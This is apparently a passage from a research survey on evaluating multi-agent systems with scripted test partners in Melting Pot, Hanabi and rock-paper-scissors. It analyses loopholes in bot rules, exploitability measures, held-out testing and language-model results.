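|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect, if it can be sure of the rule | 78.7 | 77.3–87.2 | 102.5 |
| Always defect | Notice this and defect | 21.9 | 22.1–24.0 | 34.5 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate without testing the bot | 31.6 | 25.2–29.2 | 36.3 |
| Grim trigger after two defections | Cooperate, since it can't know that one defection is free | 27.8 | 28.0–30.7 | 38.1 |
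| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate and forgive | 52.5 | 33.9–42.2 | 37.4 |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional defections | Forgive more often | 46.7 | 40.3–42.0 | 47.8 |
| Cooperate for a while, then defect | Stop cooperating after the switch | 20.9 | 24.9–28.4 | 38.3 |
| Defect until punished, then tit-for-tat | Punish, then cooperate | 42.1 | 30.1–36.8 | 38.7 |
| Defect until punished, then noisy tit-for-tat | Punish, then cooperate and forgive | 45.3 | 34.7–40.6 | 46.7 |

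In a tenth scenario, the co-player is drawn to be either an unconditional cooperator or an unconditional defector. Over all ten scenarios, OPRE averaged 48.8 points and Hypothetical Minds 40.8. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected objects more efficiently. They add that an agent can score well with a fixed policy, such as always defecting, without working out the co-player's rule.

OPRE's scores mostly look like those of an agent that always defects. All the bots in the table except the unconditional cooperator are programmed to end up defecting against such an agent. OPRE earned between 34.5 and 38.7 points with six of these eight bots. It earned more with the two noisy tit-for-tat bots (47.8 and 46.7), possibly because they sometimes cooperated by mistake. OPRE earned 2.97 times as much with the unconditional cooperator as with the unconditional defector, close to the ratio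 of 2.96 that a constant defector would get in the worked example above (4.16 and 1.41 points per meeting). At the same rate of meetings, mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat would have earned OPRE about 70 points instead of 37.4.

Nearly two thirds of OPRE's overall lead came from two scenarios, one with an unconditional cooperator and one that sometimes includes one. Its high average therefore partly reflects exploitation of a bot that never retaliates. Agapiou and colleagues state that defection is the best response to that bot, so a high score against it was not meant as a sign of cooperation. The average over all ten scenarios does not show how much of a score came from exploiting it.

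The scores also depend on speed, because an agent that finds objects faster fits more meetings into a game. Dividing each agent's score by its score with the unconditional defector can reduce this effect. Hypothetical Minds scored 2.4 times as much with tit-for-tat as with the defector, and OPRE only 1.1 times as much. In the "defect until punished" scenarios, Hypothetical Minds also defected until the bot changed its behaviour and then cooperated, as those scenarios call for.

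It did much worse with the two grim bots than with tit-for-tat, probably because it provoked them early. We can't tell from the scores whether it defected on purpose or happened to arrive with too many red objects. The second explanation would not apply in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each move is either cooperate or defect.

The best response to the same rule can differ between games. In Melting Pot's version of Chicken, two "doves" earn 3 points each, two "hawks" earn nothing, and a hawk that meets a dove earns 5 while the dove earns 2. An agent does best against a tit-for-tat bot by taking turns with it at playing hawk, so a 50% cooperation rate is a good result, as it was in Affonso's variant with a temptation payoff of 7.

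### Thresholds and loopholes

The bots in a game called Coins retaliate when the agent takes their coins. Each of the two players has a colour, and both can collect coins of either colour. Every coin earns its collector 1 point, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. The generous bot takes only its own colour until the agent has taken three of the bot's coins within 150 steps. It then takes every coin it can for the next 150 steps. A harsher version retaliates for 100 steps after losing a single coin. Two others begin their retaliation by targeting the agent's coins, even when this loses them points.

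Under the rule that Agapiou and colleagues give for the generous bot, an agent could take two of the bot's coins in every 150 steps, gain a point for each and never trigger the punishment. Their claim that an agent maximises its score with this bot by taking only its own colour is therefore not quite right. A reader can find this loophole from the rule alone, without running a game.

Their published scores for Coins are misleading for a different reason. The researchers rescaled each score so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. An agent that moved at random did so badly that all the trained agents seemed to do well by comparison. When the researchers watched the games, they found that none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate.

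### Getting the bots to clean the river

Clean Up has seven players, who earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and stop growing if it gets too dirty. Players have to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would rather eat while others clean. Several scenarios use bots that clean only under certain conditions.

| Bots' rule | Bots | Agents under test | What the scenario tests |
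|---|---|---|---|
| Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 | 4 | 3 | Whether some agents clean while the bots eat |
| Clean while at least two others do | 1 | 6 | Whether two or more agents contribute |
| Clean while at least three others do | 1 or 2 | 6 or 5 | Whether enough agents contribute to convince a more suspicious bot |
| Clean while at least three others do | 5 | 2 | Whether the agents can get the bots started |
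| Start by cleaning for at least 200 steps, then only while others do | 1 | 6 | Whether the agents contribute after a free start |

Agapiou and colleagues point out a loophole in the scenario with five suspicious bots. Once all five are cleaning, each has four others cleaning alongside it, more than the three it requires. The bots then keep one another cleaning, so the agents can eat apples for the rest of the game. A high score therefore shows that the agents triggered the rule once, but it doesn't show that they shared the work.

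The written description of this scenario also contradicts itself. It requires at least three cleaners from the group under test, but that group has only two members. If the bots wait for three others to clean, the two agents alone can't trigger them. An evaluator would have to check the code to find out which part is wrong.

Contestants found similar tricks in a 2023 competition that included Clean Up and an eight-player prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues describe agents that lined up at the start of Clean Up to recognise their teammates. One agent then cleaned just long enough to make the bots start cleaning, and from then on the agents only ate apples. The organisers note that this did not necessarily harm the group. Apples keep growing if the bots keep the river clean enough, although the bots then do all the cleaning.

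The competition ranked entries by the average return of the agents under test, excluding the bots' returns. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier baseline over 51 held-out scenarios. The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each of four games. In Clean Up, its designated cleaners switched to eating apples once they had recently seen two or three other players in the water. This is a sensible way to avoid wasted effort, but it also leaves the cleaning to conditional cleaners.

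High-scoring teams often left the bots with low returns, and Trivedi and colleagues found this problem especially severe among hand-written entries. They recommend also measuring the whole group's welfare. When the bots are conditional cleaners, an evaluator could also report how much of the cleaning the agents did themselves.

Exploitation did not work in every game. The winning program mostly collected red objects in the prisoner's dilemma, and the organisers' analysis rated it the weakest of eight entries at that game. It won because of its results in the other games. Another team complained that some bots encourage players to defect by tolerating one or more defections before retaliating. This is true for a player that knows the rule, since it can defect as many times as the bot tolerates and then cooperate.

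### Readable rules, unreadable skills

An evaluator can change one line of a controller, such as the one that sets how many cleaners a bot waits for, without changing the bot's movement skills. The evaluator can then test whether an agent responds to the rule itself. Training a new bot for each threshold would be slower and might also change how well the bot moves.

The learned skills are harder to check. Before using a bot, the developers run 10 to 30 games with other bots and reject it if it doesn't pursue its goal. A bot that passes may still behave differently with an unfamiliar agent that blocks its path or takes the objects it needs. In a rock-paper-scissors game, Cross and colleagues found that a bot meant to observe what its opponent was collecting and choose the counter often repeated the same choice instead. This shows that a bot can pass these checks and still not match its description,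 but not how often Puppet bots fail, because that bot had no hand-written controller.

Mistakes of this kind add noise at an unknown rate. The noisy tit-for-tat bot already defects occasionally by design, and any errors in collecting objects add to that. An evaluator could measure these errors by recording the controller's goal before each meeting and comparing it with what the bot collected. This would also show whether a bot makes more mistakes with some agents than with others, which would make the agents' scores hard to compare.

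Writing the movements by hand would avoid the problem, and two of the competition's teams showed that it can be done. One team identified objects and players from the colours of particular pixels, and both used standard search algorithms to find paths. But each game needed its own program, whereas the Puppet method needs only new goals, more training and a short controller.

The code for the games and more than 256 test scenarios is public in Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* repository. Researchers still use the games, as in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026). In the 2023 competition, one team found that training with the published bots helped little. Hand-coding was more effective, because programmers could watch their programs play the public scenarios and adjust the code. The final scenarios used different bots, but the organisers concluded that these scenarios were still more like the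 public ones than expected.

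## Rule-based players in Hanabi

Unlike Melting Pot, Hanabi involves no movement, so a short list of rules can determine everything a player does. The hard part is the hints, which can mean more than they literally state.

Hanabi is a common-payoff card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which the team can earn back by discarding. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of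 its three lives, and the game ends when it has none left.

### Conventions as ordered rules

A convention is an agreed meaning for a hint. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the red 1 is already on the table. A player holds a second red 1, which is useless, and a blue 1, which is playable. Her partner could point out both 1s, but points out only the blue card. If the two have agreed to point out only playable cards, she can play it at once. Without that agreement, she knows only that the card is blue. Three of the ten blue cards are 1s, so if she can see no other blue cards, the chance that hers is playable is 30%.

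Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, define a rule-based agent as one that goes through a list of rules in order of priority and follows the first one that applies. A player called IGGI, from Walton-Rivers and colleagues' collection, has five rules:

1. Play a card if you know exactly what it is and it fits.
2. Play a card if it is certain to fit, even if you don't know exactly what it is.
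3. Tell another player the colour or number of a playable card.
4. Discard a card that you know is no longer playable.
5. Discard the card you have held the longest.

A convention needs one rule for giving the hint and another for acting on it. IGGI has only the first. It points out playable cards but would keep the blue 1 in the example because it plays only cards that are certain to fit. Piers, another player in the collection, also plays cards that are at least 60% likely to fit, as long as the team has more than one life, but it would keep the blue 1 too. If its partner pointed out both 1s, however, Piers would calculate that 12 of the 14 remaining 1s fit and play one of its two, with an even chance of choosing the useless red one. The most useful hint therefore depends on the partner's rules.

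Canaan and colleagues wrote a rule for playing a card that another player has just pointed out, then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the best order for a set of 72 rules. Some version of the new rule came first in 24 of the 30 best lists when the players were copies of one another, but in only 13 of 30 when they played with Walton-Rivers and colleagues' partners, some of which give random hints. A convention can raise scores a lot among players who share it. In *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, Goodman (2019) raised his search program's two-player score from 17.7 to 20.4 by having it treat a card as playable if a hint pointed out that card alone.

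### Seven partners, one deliberately flawed

Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested eleven programs with seven rule-based partners. Four were IGGI, Piers, and two cautious players from earlier research, Internal and Outer. The others were Flawed, Legal Random, which makes any allowed move, and a player by Van den Bergh and colleagues that, like Piers, will risk playing a card that is at least 60% likely to be playable. Each game combined one program under test with one to four copies of a partner.

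Flawed gives random hints and plays any card with at least a 25% chance of fitting. 1s make up 30% of the deck and all fit at the start, so Flawed will often play a card it knows nothing about. But it plays safe cards first, so a partner can prevent some of the damage by giving it plenty of information. The table shows average points for eight of the eleven programs.

| Program under test | With all seven partners | With Flawed |
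|---|---|---|
| Piers | 11.18 | 3.24 |
| IGGI | 10.96 | 3.26 |
| Van den Bergh | 10.88 | 3.23 |
| Search that predicts its partner | 10.74 | 4.82 |
| Outer | 10.20 | 2.96 |
| Ordinary search | 5.90 | 1.80 |
| Flawed | 5.02 | 1.59 |
| Legal Random | 4.59 | 1.65 |

The predicting program scored almost 50% more with Flawed than any other program did. It had a copy of its partner's rules, so the result shows how much it helps to understand Flawed, but not whether an agent could learn to understand Flawed by watching it play. The overall average hides most of this advantage, because Flawed is only one of seven partners.

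Legal Random's score of 4.59 mostly reflects its partners' skill. It scored 1.68 in two-player games but 6.53 in five-player games, where four copies of the partner could score most of the points.

In these scores, a team keeps its points after losing its last life. Later research often uses a stricter rule that gives the team zero. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) used the stricter rule in two-player games. None of the seven rule-based players averaged more than 0.16 points with Flawed, so under that rule, their scores with Flawed show almost nothing about how they differ.

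### A competition with undisclosed partners

Some of the same researchers organised a competition in 2018, which Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle describe in *The 2018 Hanabi competition*. In its mixed track, entrants did not know which partners their programs would play with. They could test their programs on a website, but with different partners from those used in the final. The organisers later revealed that five of the seven partners in the final came from the 2017 collection and two were new.

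| Partner | Source | Goodman's entry | Canaan and colleagues' entry | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | new | 18.71 | 18.06 | 7.68 |
| Piers | 2017 | 18.09 | 17.57 | 6.89 |
| Van den Bergh | 2017 | 17.54 | 17.10 | 6.93 |
| IGGI | 2017 | 17.15 | 17.20 | 7.08 |
| Internal | 2017 | 13.10 | 13.72 | 4.52 |
| Handcrafted | new | 4.61 | 3.01 | 1.00 |
| Flawed | 2017 | 3.48 | 3.31 | 1.71 |
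| **Average** | | **13.24** | **12.85** | **5.12** |

Entrants could not tune their programs to the exact roster because it was concealed, but they could still guess much of it. Canaan and colleagues evolved their rule order against the seven partners from 2017, five of which were in the final. Goodman's program estimated which of ten strategies each partner was using. Eight of the ten came from the 2017 paper, and four of those were in the final. His program trailed the other entry most when paired with Internal, which was not on his list.

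The two entries scored almost the same with the five published partners, averaging 13.87 and 13.78 points. More than four fifths of Goodman's lead came from the two new partners. This suggests that the new partners separated the entries better, but most of their contribution came from Handcrafted, which scores very poorly even with copies of itself. Its only rule for playing a card is part of an advanced technique called a finesse. Without Handcrafted, Goodman's lead would have been about half as large.

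For 2019, the organisers returned to the partners from the 2017 paper. They also added a track in which each partner keeps the same label from game to game, so that entrants can learn how that partner plays. In their 2020 study, Canaan and colleagues rewrote all seven of the published partners in Python, released the code and trained agents with them. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation* (2023) reused that code for its own rule-based players.

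Rewriting the partners in Python also changed how well one of them played. The Van den Bergh player scored 13.39 with a copy of itself in the original Java code and 16.12 in Python, although both versions follow the same list of rules. The list leaves details open, such as how to choose between two equally good hints.

### Why high scores do not transfer

Canaan and colleagues used the rewritten partners to test Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning method. They trained five agents separately by self-play and a sixth with all seven rule-based partners. The table shows average scores in two-player games for Piers, for the self-play agent that did best with the rule-based partners, and for the agent trained with them.

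| Agent under test | Copy of itself | IGGI | Internal | Outer | Van den Bergh | Piers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | 16.92 | 16.85 | 13.67 | 15.65 | 17.23 | 16.92 |
| Rainbow, self-play | 18.95 | 4.08 | 3.76 | 7.05 | 8.94 | 8.83 |
| Rainbow, trained with all seven | 5.62 | 16.31 | 10.85 | 13.67 | 15.70 | 15.80 |

The self-play agent also scored between 18.3 and 19.2 with the four other agents trained in the same way, but less than half as much with every rule-based partner. An evaluator who tested it only with the similarly trained agents would have wrongly concluded that it worked well with strangers. The agent trained with the rule-based partners did well with them but badly with itself.

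Agents trained only with IGGI or only with Outer did even worse, scoring 0.37 with copies of themselves. Canaan and colleagues suggest that these agents learned only half of a convention. IGGI and Outer both prefer to point out playable cards, so an agent trained with either one can learn to trust every hint. But neither acts on incomplete information, so the agent never learns that pointing out an unplayable card can cost a life, and two such agents would mislead each other.

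The choice of training partner also affects how well an agent plays with others. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, found that most agents learned to play well only with partners they had trained with, but training with one partner led to a much more general way of playing.

Hand-written players can also depend on their own conventions. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, paired publicly available players with one another. SmartBot, a rule-based player that uses common human conventions, averaged 23.3 points with a copy of itself but 10.4 with other programs. HolmesBot, also rule-based, averaged 20.7 with a copy of itself and 6.2 with other programs. Most of the other programs were learned agents, several of them closely related, so a different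 set of partners could have produced much smaller drops.

### Readable code and predictable partners

A human partner may not understand a player's moves even if an evaluator can read its program. In the "hat-guessing" strategy described by Canaan and colleagues in 2018, each possible hand has a number that stands for an instruction, such as "play your first card". The player giving a hint adds up the numbers for everyone else's hands and uses a fixed code to turn the total into a hint. The others can see every hand but their own, so each can work out the missing number and follow the instruction. Five such players average 24.7 points, but a person who doesn't know the code would see only hints that seem unrelated to the cards.

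*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) studied predictability by having 29 people play three games with each of two partners. One partner was SmartBot, and the other was trained with Other-Play, a reinforcement-learning method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions that strangers would not understand. The participants did not know which partner was which.

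Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners (p = 0.709), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better Hanabi player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant complained of the Other-Play agent: "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

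Experienced players were especially critical of the Other-Play agent, while novices rated it and SmartBot similarly. Siu and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable partner prevents experts from using what they know. As evidence, they note that experience correlated significantly with score only in games with SmartBot. This is weak support because the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to show a real difference.

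The study compared only two programs, so it can't show that people prefer rule-based partners in general. The same team's 2025 experiment, with 241 participants, suggests that they don't. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to neural networks trained by off-belief learning, so a network can be easy for people to play with even if evaluators find it hard to inspect. The basic version of off-belief learning relies on the literal meaning of hints about the cards instead of on conventions.

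In the later study, participants rated SmartBot and the Other-Play agent similarly. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports the earlier study, although that study found a clear preference for SmartBot. The results may differ because 19 of the 29 earlier participants considered themselves experienced, and experienced players were the ones who disliked the Other-Play agent.

Participants in the 2025 experiment could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they flagged a played card, the information available to the partner already showed that the card wouldn't fit. An evaluator can count such mistakes without human participants. The partners' average scores with other programs, in contrast, did not correlate significantly with people's ratings once the researchers excluded a partner that moved at random.

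### Models of human players

Recent work has moved towards test partners that imitate people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues trained four models on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community. They wanted partners that were cheaper than human participants and behaved the same way in every test.

The three-player imitation models lost all their lives in about 70% of games with copies of themselves, because they could not handle unfamiliar situations. The researchers then trained the models further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour. This reduced the share of games lost this way to 0.3% and made the models only slightly worse at predicting human moves.

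The researchers also conceal the test partners more thoroughly than the 2018 competition did. They keep the models on their own server, where entrants can't download them, and each entrant registers in advance and gets only one run of 1,000 games. Entrants can train on 3,079 published human games.

The best two-player entry was an off-belief learning agent, which scored 21.0 without human games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored 5.4. Adding a description of the community's conventions to its prompt raised this to 9.9, but its median score was still zero. In three-player games, the same description made almost no difference (14.6 points against 14.4). DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each test, and newer models might do much better.

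All the human games follow the H-group conventions, a collection of techniques that the community's players wrote down and combine in different ways, so the learned models imitate conventions that are partly hand-written. A high score with these models is good evidence that an agent can play with people who use the conventions, but much weaker evidence that it can play with beginners or groups with other habits. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the models with human partners.

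Rule-based players remain useful in studies of people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about cooperation. Its 94 participants each played two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers, and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. Piers followed the same rules with every participant, whereas the human partners varied.

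## Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots as a measured test population

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, so its players have nothing to cooperate on. It is still useful for judging rosters of scripted co-players, because researchers have measured how exploitable the scripts are and how well an agent trained with some of them does against the rest. Tests of cooperation usually leave both uncertain.

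*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 bots from two contests that Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised in 1999 and 2000. Twenty-five are contest entries, and 18 are seed bots, mostly simple programs for the entrants to beat. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round scores 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Bots see all earlier moves but not their opponent's name. All 43 are available in OpenSpiel, a free library of games.

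A player that picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Billings told entrants in the contest's online discussion not to submit such a player, because it would finish in the middle of the field (*RoShamBo Programming Competition*, 1999). To win, a bot has to find patterns in its opponents' moves, and acting on those patterns can make its own moves predictable.

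### From always rock to Iocaine Powder

The simplest bot, rockbot, plays rock in every round and loses all 1,000 to an opponent that always plays paper.

Freqbot2 counts the opponent's past moves and plays whatever beats the most frequent one. In the code Billings posted, it opens with rock because it has nothing to count yet. Against rockbot it therefore ties the first round, then plays paper and wins the other 999. But an opponent can use this rule to predict every move and win all 1,000 rounds. It plays paper in round 1, then rock in round 2 to beat freqbot2's scissors, and continues the same way.

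Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor, won the first contest and came third in the second, according to *Roshambo*, a page kept by the ICGA, a computer games association. The bot predicts moves in several ways. One counts frequencies as freqbot2 does, and others search the match for earlier occurrences of the latest sequence of moves and look at what came next. Each prediction leads to six possible replies, depending on how far ahead the opponent is thinking. Bozsolik's *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo* explains these with an example in which the predictor expects rock. The last three replies come from applying the predictor to Iocaine Powder's own moves, where it again expects rock.

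| Assumption about the opponent | Opponent's expected move | Iocaine Powder's reply |
|---|---|---|
| It follows its usual pattern | Rock | Paper |
| It foresees that paper | Scissors | Rock |
| It foresees that rock | Paper | Scissors |
| It uses the same predictor on Iocaine Powder | Paper | Scissors |
| It foresees that scissors | Rock | Paper |
| It foresees that paper | Scissors | Rock |

Thinking another step ahead would only repeat replies already in the table. The six replies include each move twice, so the program needs a way to choose. It tracks how well each reply would have done so far and follows the one with the best record. It also compares records over different periods, such as the last 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds, in case the opponent changes its strategy.

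One of Iocaine Powder's predictors guesses at random. If an opponent anticipates all the others, their records turn negative, the random predictor's record of about zero becomes the best, and Iocaine Powder plays randomly. It therefore loses little even to a stronger opponent.

Each of these parts is easy to understand, but a reader can't easily tell what Iocaine Powder will do in round 500 without running it, because its move depends on how well dozens of competing replies have done so far. Although a person wrote its rules, the bot is much harder to predict from them than rockbot or freqbot2.

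### Four measures and a small example

With u(a, j) again standing for player a's average points against bot j, and n for the number of bots, Lanctot and colleagues use these measures:

population return(a) = (1/n) · Σ_j u(a, j)

exploitability(a) = max over all possible policies b of u(b, a)

within-population exploitability(a) = max over bots j on the roster of u(j, a)

aggregate score(a) = population return(a) − within-population exploitability(a)

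Population return is the player's average return against the bots on the roster, weighted equally. Within-population exploitability is the most that any bot on the roster wins from the player. In a zero-sum game u(j, a) = −u(a, j), so exploitability is the player's lowest return against any bot, with the sign reversed. The aggregate score is population return minus exploitability, which equals the average return plus the lowest return.

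The table shows the measures for a roster of three bots: always rock, the frequency counter and a random player. Each bot's average includes a match against itself, which is worth zero.

| Bot | Against always rock | Against frequency counter | Against random | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −999 | 0 | −333 | 999 | −1,332 | 1,000 |
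| Frequency counter | 999 | 0 | 0 | 333 | 0 | 333 | 1,000 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An opponent that knows the frequency counter's rule wins every round against it, but on this roster the frequency counter looks impossible to exploit. A fourth bot that works out the frequency counter's next move and plays the move that beats it would win 1,000 points from the frequency counter and break even with the other two. Adding this bot would lower the frequency counter's aggregate score from 333 to about −1,000, even though the frequency counter's rule would be the same.

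### Why a roster can only give a lower bound

Within-population exploitability can't exceed true exploitability, because the best opponent on a roster can't do better than the best possible opponent. A high figure therefore proves that a player has a weakness, but a player with a low figure may still have weaknesses that no bot on the roster exploits.

Lanctot and colleagues estimated how much of each bot's weakness goes unexploited by the other bots on their roster. For each bot, they trained eight opponents to beat it, using two reinforcement-learning methods with four lengths of memory each. Averaged over the 43 bots, the best trained opponent won 420 points per match and the best opponent on the roster won 316, or about three quarters as many. For most individual bots, this share was between half and all.

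The trained opponents, too, give only a lower bound on how much a bot can lose. One bot, pibot, takes its moves from the digits of pi. No bot on the roster won more than 81 points from it on average, but an opponent that knew the moves came from pi would win all 1,000 rounds because, as Bozsolik points out, it could predict every move.

In practice, even the random player could be exploited through its random number generator. Billings announced during the first contest that Tim Dierks had written a program that reverse-engineered the generator and scored 100% against the random player. He kept it out of the official event. Within the roster, the random bot's measured exploitability is only 1.2 points.

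Chance can also push the estimate above the true value. A single match between random players typically ends about 26 points from zero. If an evaluator plays only a few matches per opponent and then takes the worst result, part of that result will be bad luck. Lanctot and colleagues measured an exploitability of 9.3 for a uniformly random agent this way, although the true figure is zero. For the 43 bots, they averaged 1,000 matches per pair, which makes this error very small.

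### Average and worst case among the 43

The table shows eight of the 43 bots, with their ranks by aggregate score.

| Bot | Approach | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | Iocaine Powder with more predictors | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 | 1 |
| Iocaine Powder | Layered second-guessing | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 | 2 |
| Phasenbott | Switches to whichever strategy is winning | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 | 7 |
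| Randbot | Random | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 17 |
| RussRocker4 | Predicts from recent moves | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 | 29 |
| Freqbot2 | Counts frequencies | −341.7 | 999.0 | −1,340.7 | 39 |
| Rockbot | Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 | 42 |
| Antiflatbot | Written to exploit one other seed bot | −648.4 | 999.0 | −1,647.4 | 43 |

The frequency counter came first in the three-bot example but ranks 39th in this population. Antiflatbot, an extreme case of fitting a program to a known co-player, finishes last by both average and aggregate score.

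The choice of measure matters most in the middle of the table. RussRocker4 earns far more on average than the random bot, but one opponent beats it by 530 points. The random bot ranks 27th by average but 17th by aggregate score. Adding the two measures with equal weight is only a convention, and Lanctot and colleagues say other weights may suit other purposes.

Before the first contest, contestant Randolph Jones predicted that the winner would owe the result to luck in which other programs entered. Billings replied that the exact makeup of the field would have little effect on the outcome. The results at the top mostly support Billings. Iocaine Powder stayed in the top three when the field changed, and it and Greenberg lead the 43 bots on average and aggregate score.

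A very simple strategy can score well against a very uneven field. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* (2011) describes a hypothetical field of ten opponents, nine that play randomly and one that always plays rock. Always playing paper would average 100 points per match against them, more than random play would, even though it is as exploitable as always playing rock.

### Training on some bots and testing on others

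Lanctot and colleagues first tested whether a neural network could learn to predict the bots' moves. They trained it on matches among 30 randomly chosen bots, then tested it on matches that included the other 13, and repeated this with ten different splits. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Bot whose moves the network predicts | Opponent was in training | Opponent is new |
|---|---|---|
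| Was in training | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| Is new | 57.8% | 55.7% |

The network predicted new bots' moves much better than chance, so the bots have habits in common. Accuracy fell by about 11 points when the predicted bot was new, but by only about 2 when its opponent was new. The network's input did not include the bot's identity, so it had to identify the bot from its moves.

The researchers then trained an agent to win using IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning method. When the agent was trained and tested against all 43 bots, it scored about 220 points per match. When it was trained against 33 and tested only against the other ten, it scored 120 to 130, averaged over 50 different choices of the ten. Testing the agent only against its training opponents would therefore have overestimated its performance against new bots by roughly 95 points.

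Methods that never trained with any of the bots did better than the IMPALA agent did against its held-out bots. One of them adjusts to its opponent during a match by checking which simple rules, such as repeating the opponent's last move, would have earned the most so far. It averaged 165 points against all 43 bots, and a language model averaged 201. The comparison is reasonably fair because, over 50 random draws, the ten held-out bots should be about as hard to beat as the whole roster. Much of what the IMPALA agent learned seems to have been how to beat particular bots rather than how to figure out a new one.

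Even 120 to 130 may be too high for unfamiliar opponents. The held-out bots came from the same contests as the training bots, and some closely resemble others on the roster. Marble and Granite, for example, have population returns of 148.7 and 149.3 and exploitabilities of 241.0 and 241.8. If one of them is among the ten held-out bots, the other has a 79% chance of being among the 33 in training. An evaluator could make the test stricter by holding out whole groups of similar bots.

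Lanctot and colleagues reduced the gap slightly by also training the agent to name the bot it was facing, which raised its held-out scores by about 11 to 16 points. They then trained agents against all 43 bots and another learning agent, so that the agents would also learn to protect themselves. The best one scored 247 in aggregate, just behind Iocaine Powder. But like the strategies trained on the Axelrod library, it met the same opponents in training and testing, so its score does not measure how well it would do against new bots.

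### Language models on the same roster

The language model that averaged 201 points was the largest version of Chinchilla, a model family from 2022. Before each round, the researchers gave it the moves so far and asked it to predict the opponent's next move. A simple program then played the move that would beat the prediction. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Gemma 3, a family of open models from 2025. Model sizes are given in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

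| Model | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 400 million | 110.1 | 323.0 | −212.9 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 198.6 | 165.4 | 33.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 167.0 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

The largest Chinchilla model would have ranked fourth among the bots. It earned hardly more on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but it lost far less to its worst opponent. The smallest Gemma model did much better than a somewhat larger Chinchilla model, but the largest Gemma model did worse than the largest Chinchilla model.

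Six very weak bots, including rockbot and freqbot2, account for two thirds of the largest Chinchilla model's average score. The model won at least 846 points from each of them, and without them it would have averaged 79 points instead of 201. Its average result was a loss against 15 of the 43 bots, though never by more than 46 points. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* notes that the original contest counted any margin of up to 50 points as a tie.

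The 45.8 figure greatly understates how exploitable this agent is. It always acts on the model's most likely prediction, without randomizing. An opponent with a copy of the model could make the same prediction, work out the agent's reply and beat it in every round. No bot on the roster could do this, because they all predate the model by two decades.

Hennes and colleagues also had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write complete programs for the game. In each of 20 steps, the model received programs it had written earlier and wrote a new one to beat a mixture of them. It did not train against the 43 bots. The most successful version of this method averaged 159.8 points, with an exploitability of 37.7 and an aggregate score of 122.1. One program from another version averaged 238 points, which would put it between Iocaine Powder and Phasenbott.

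That program combines many predictors, favours those with the best recent record and includes several levels of second-guessing, much like Iocaine Powder. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably included writing about strategies for this game, but argue that the model still had to respond to a new mixture of opponents each time. Egnor's source code has long been public, however, so the results can't show how much of the design is original. The bots held out of the experiment may also have been in the training data.

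When the model was given no information about opposing programs, the programs it produced still averaged 135 points, but they lost to their worst opponents by an average of 614. An evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have missed these losses almost completely.

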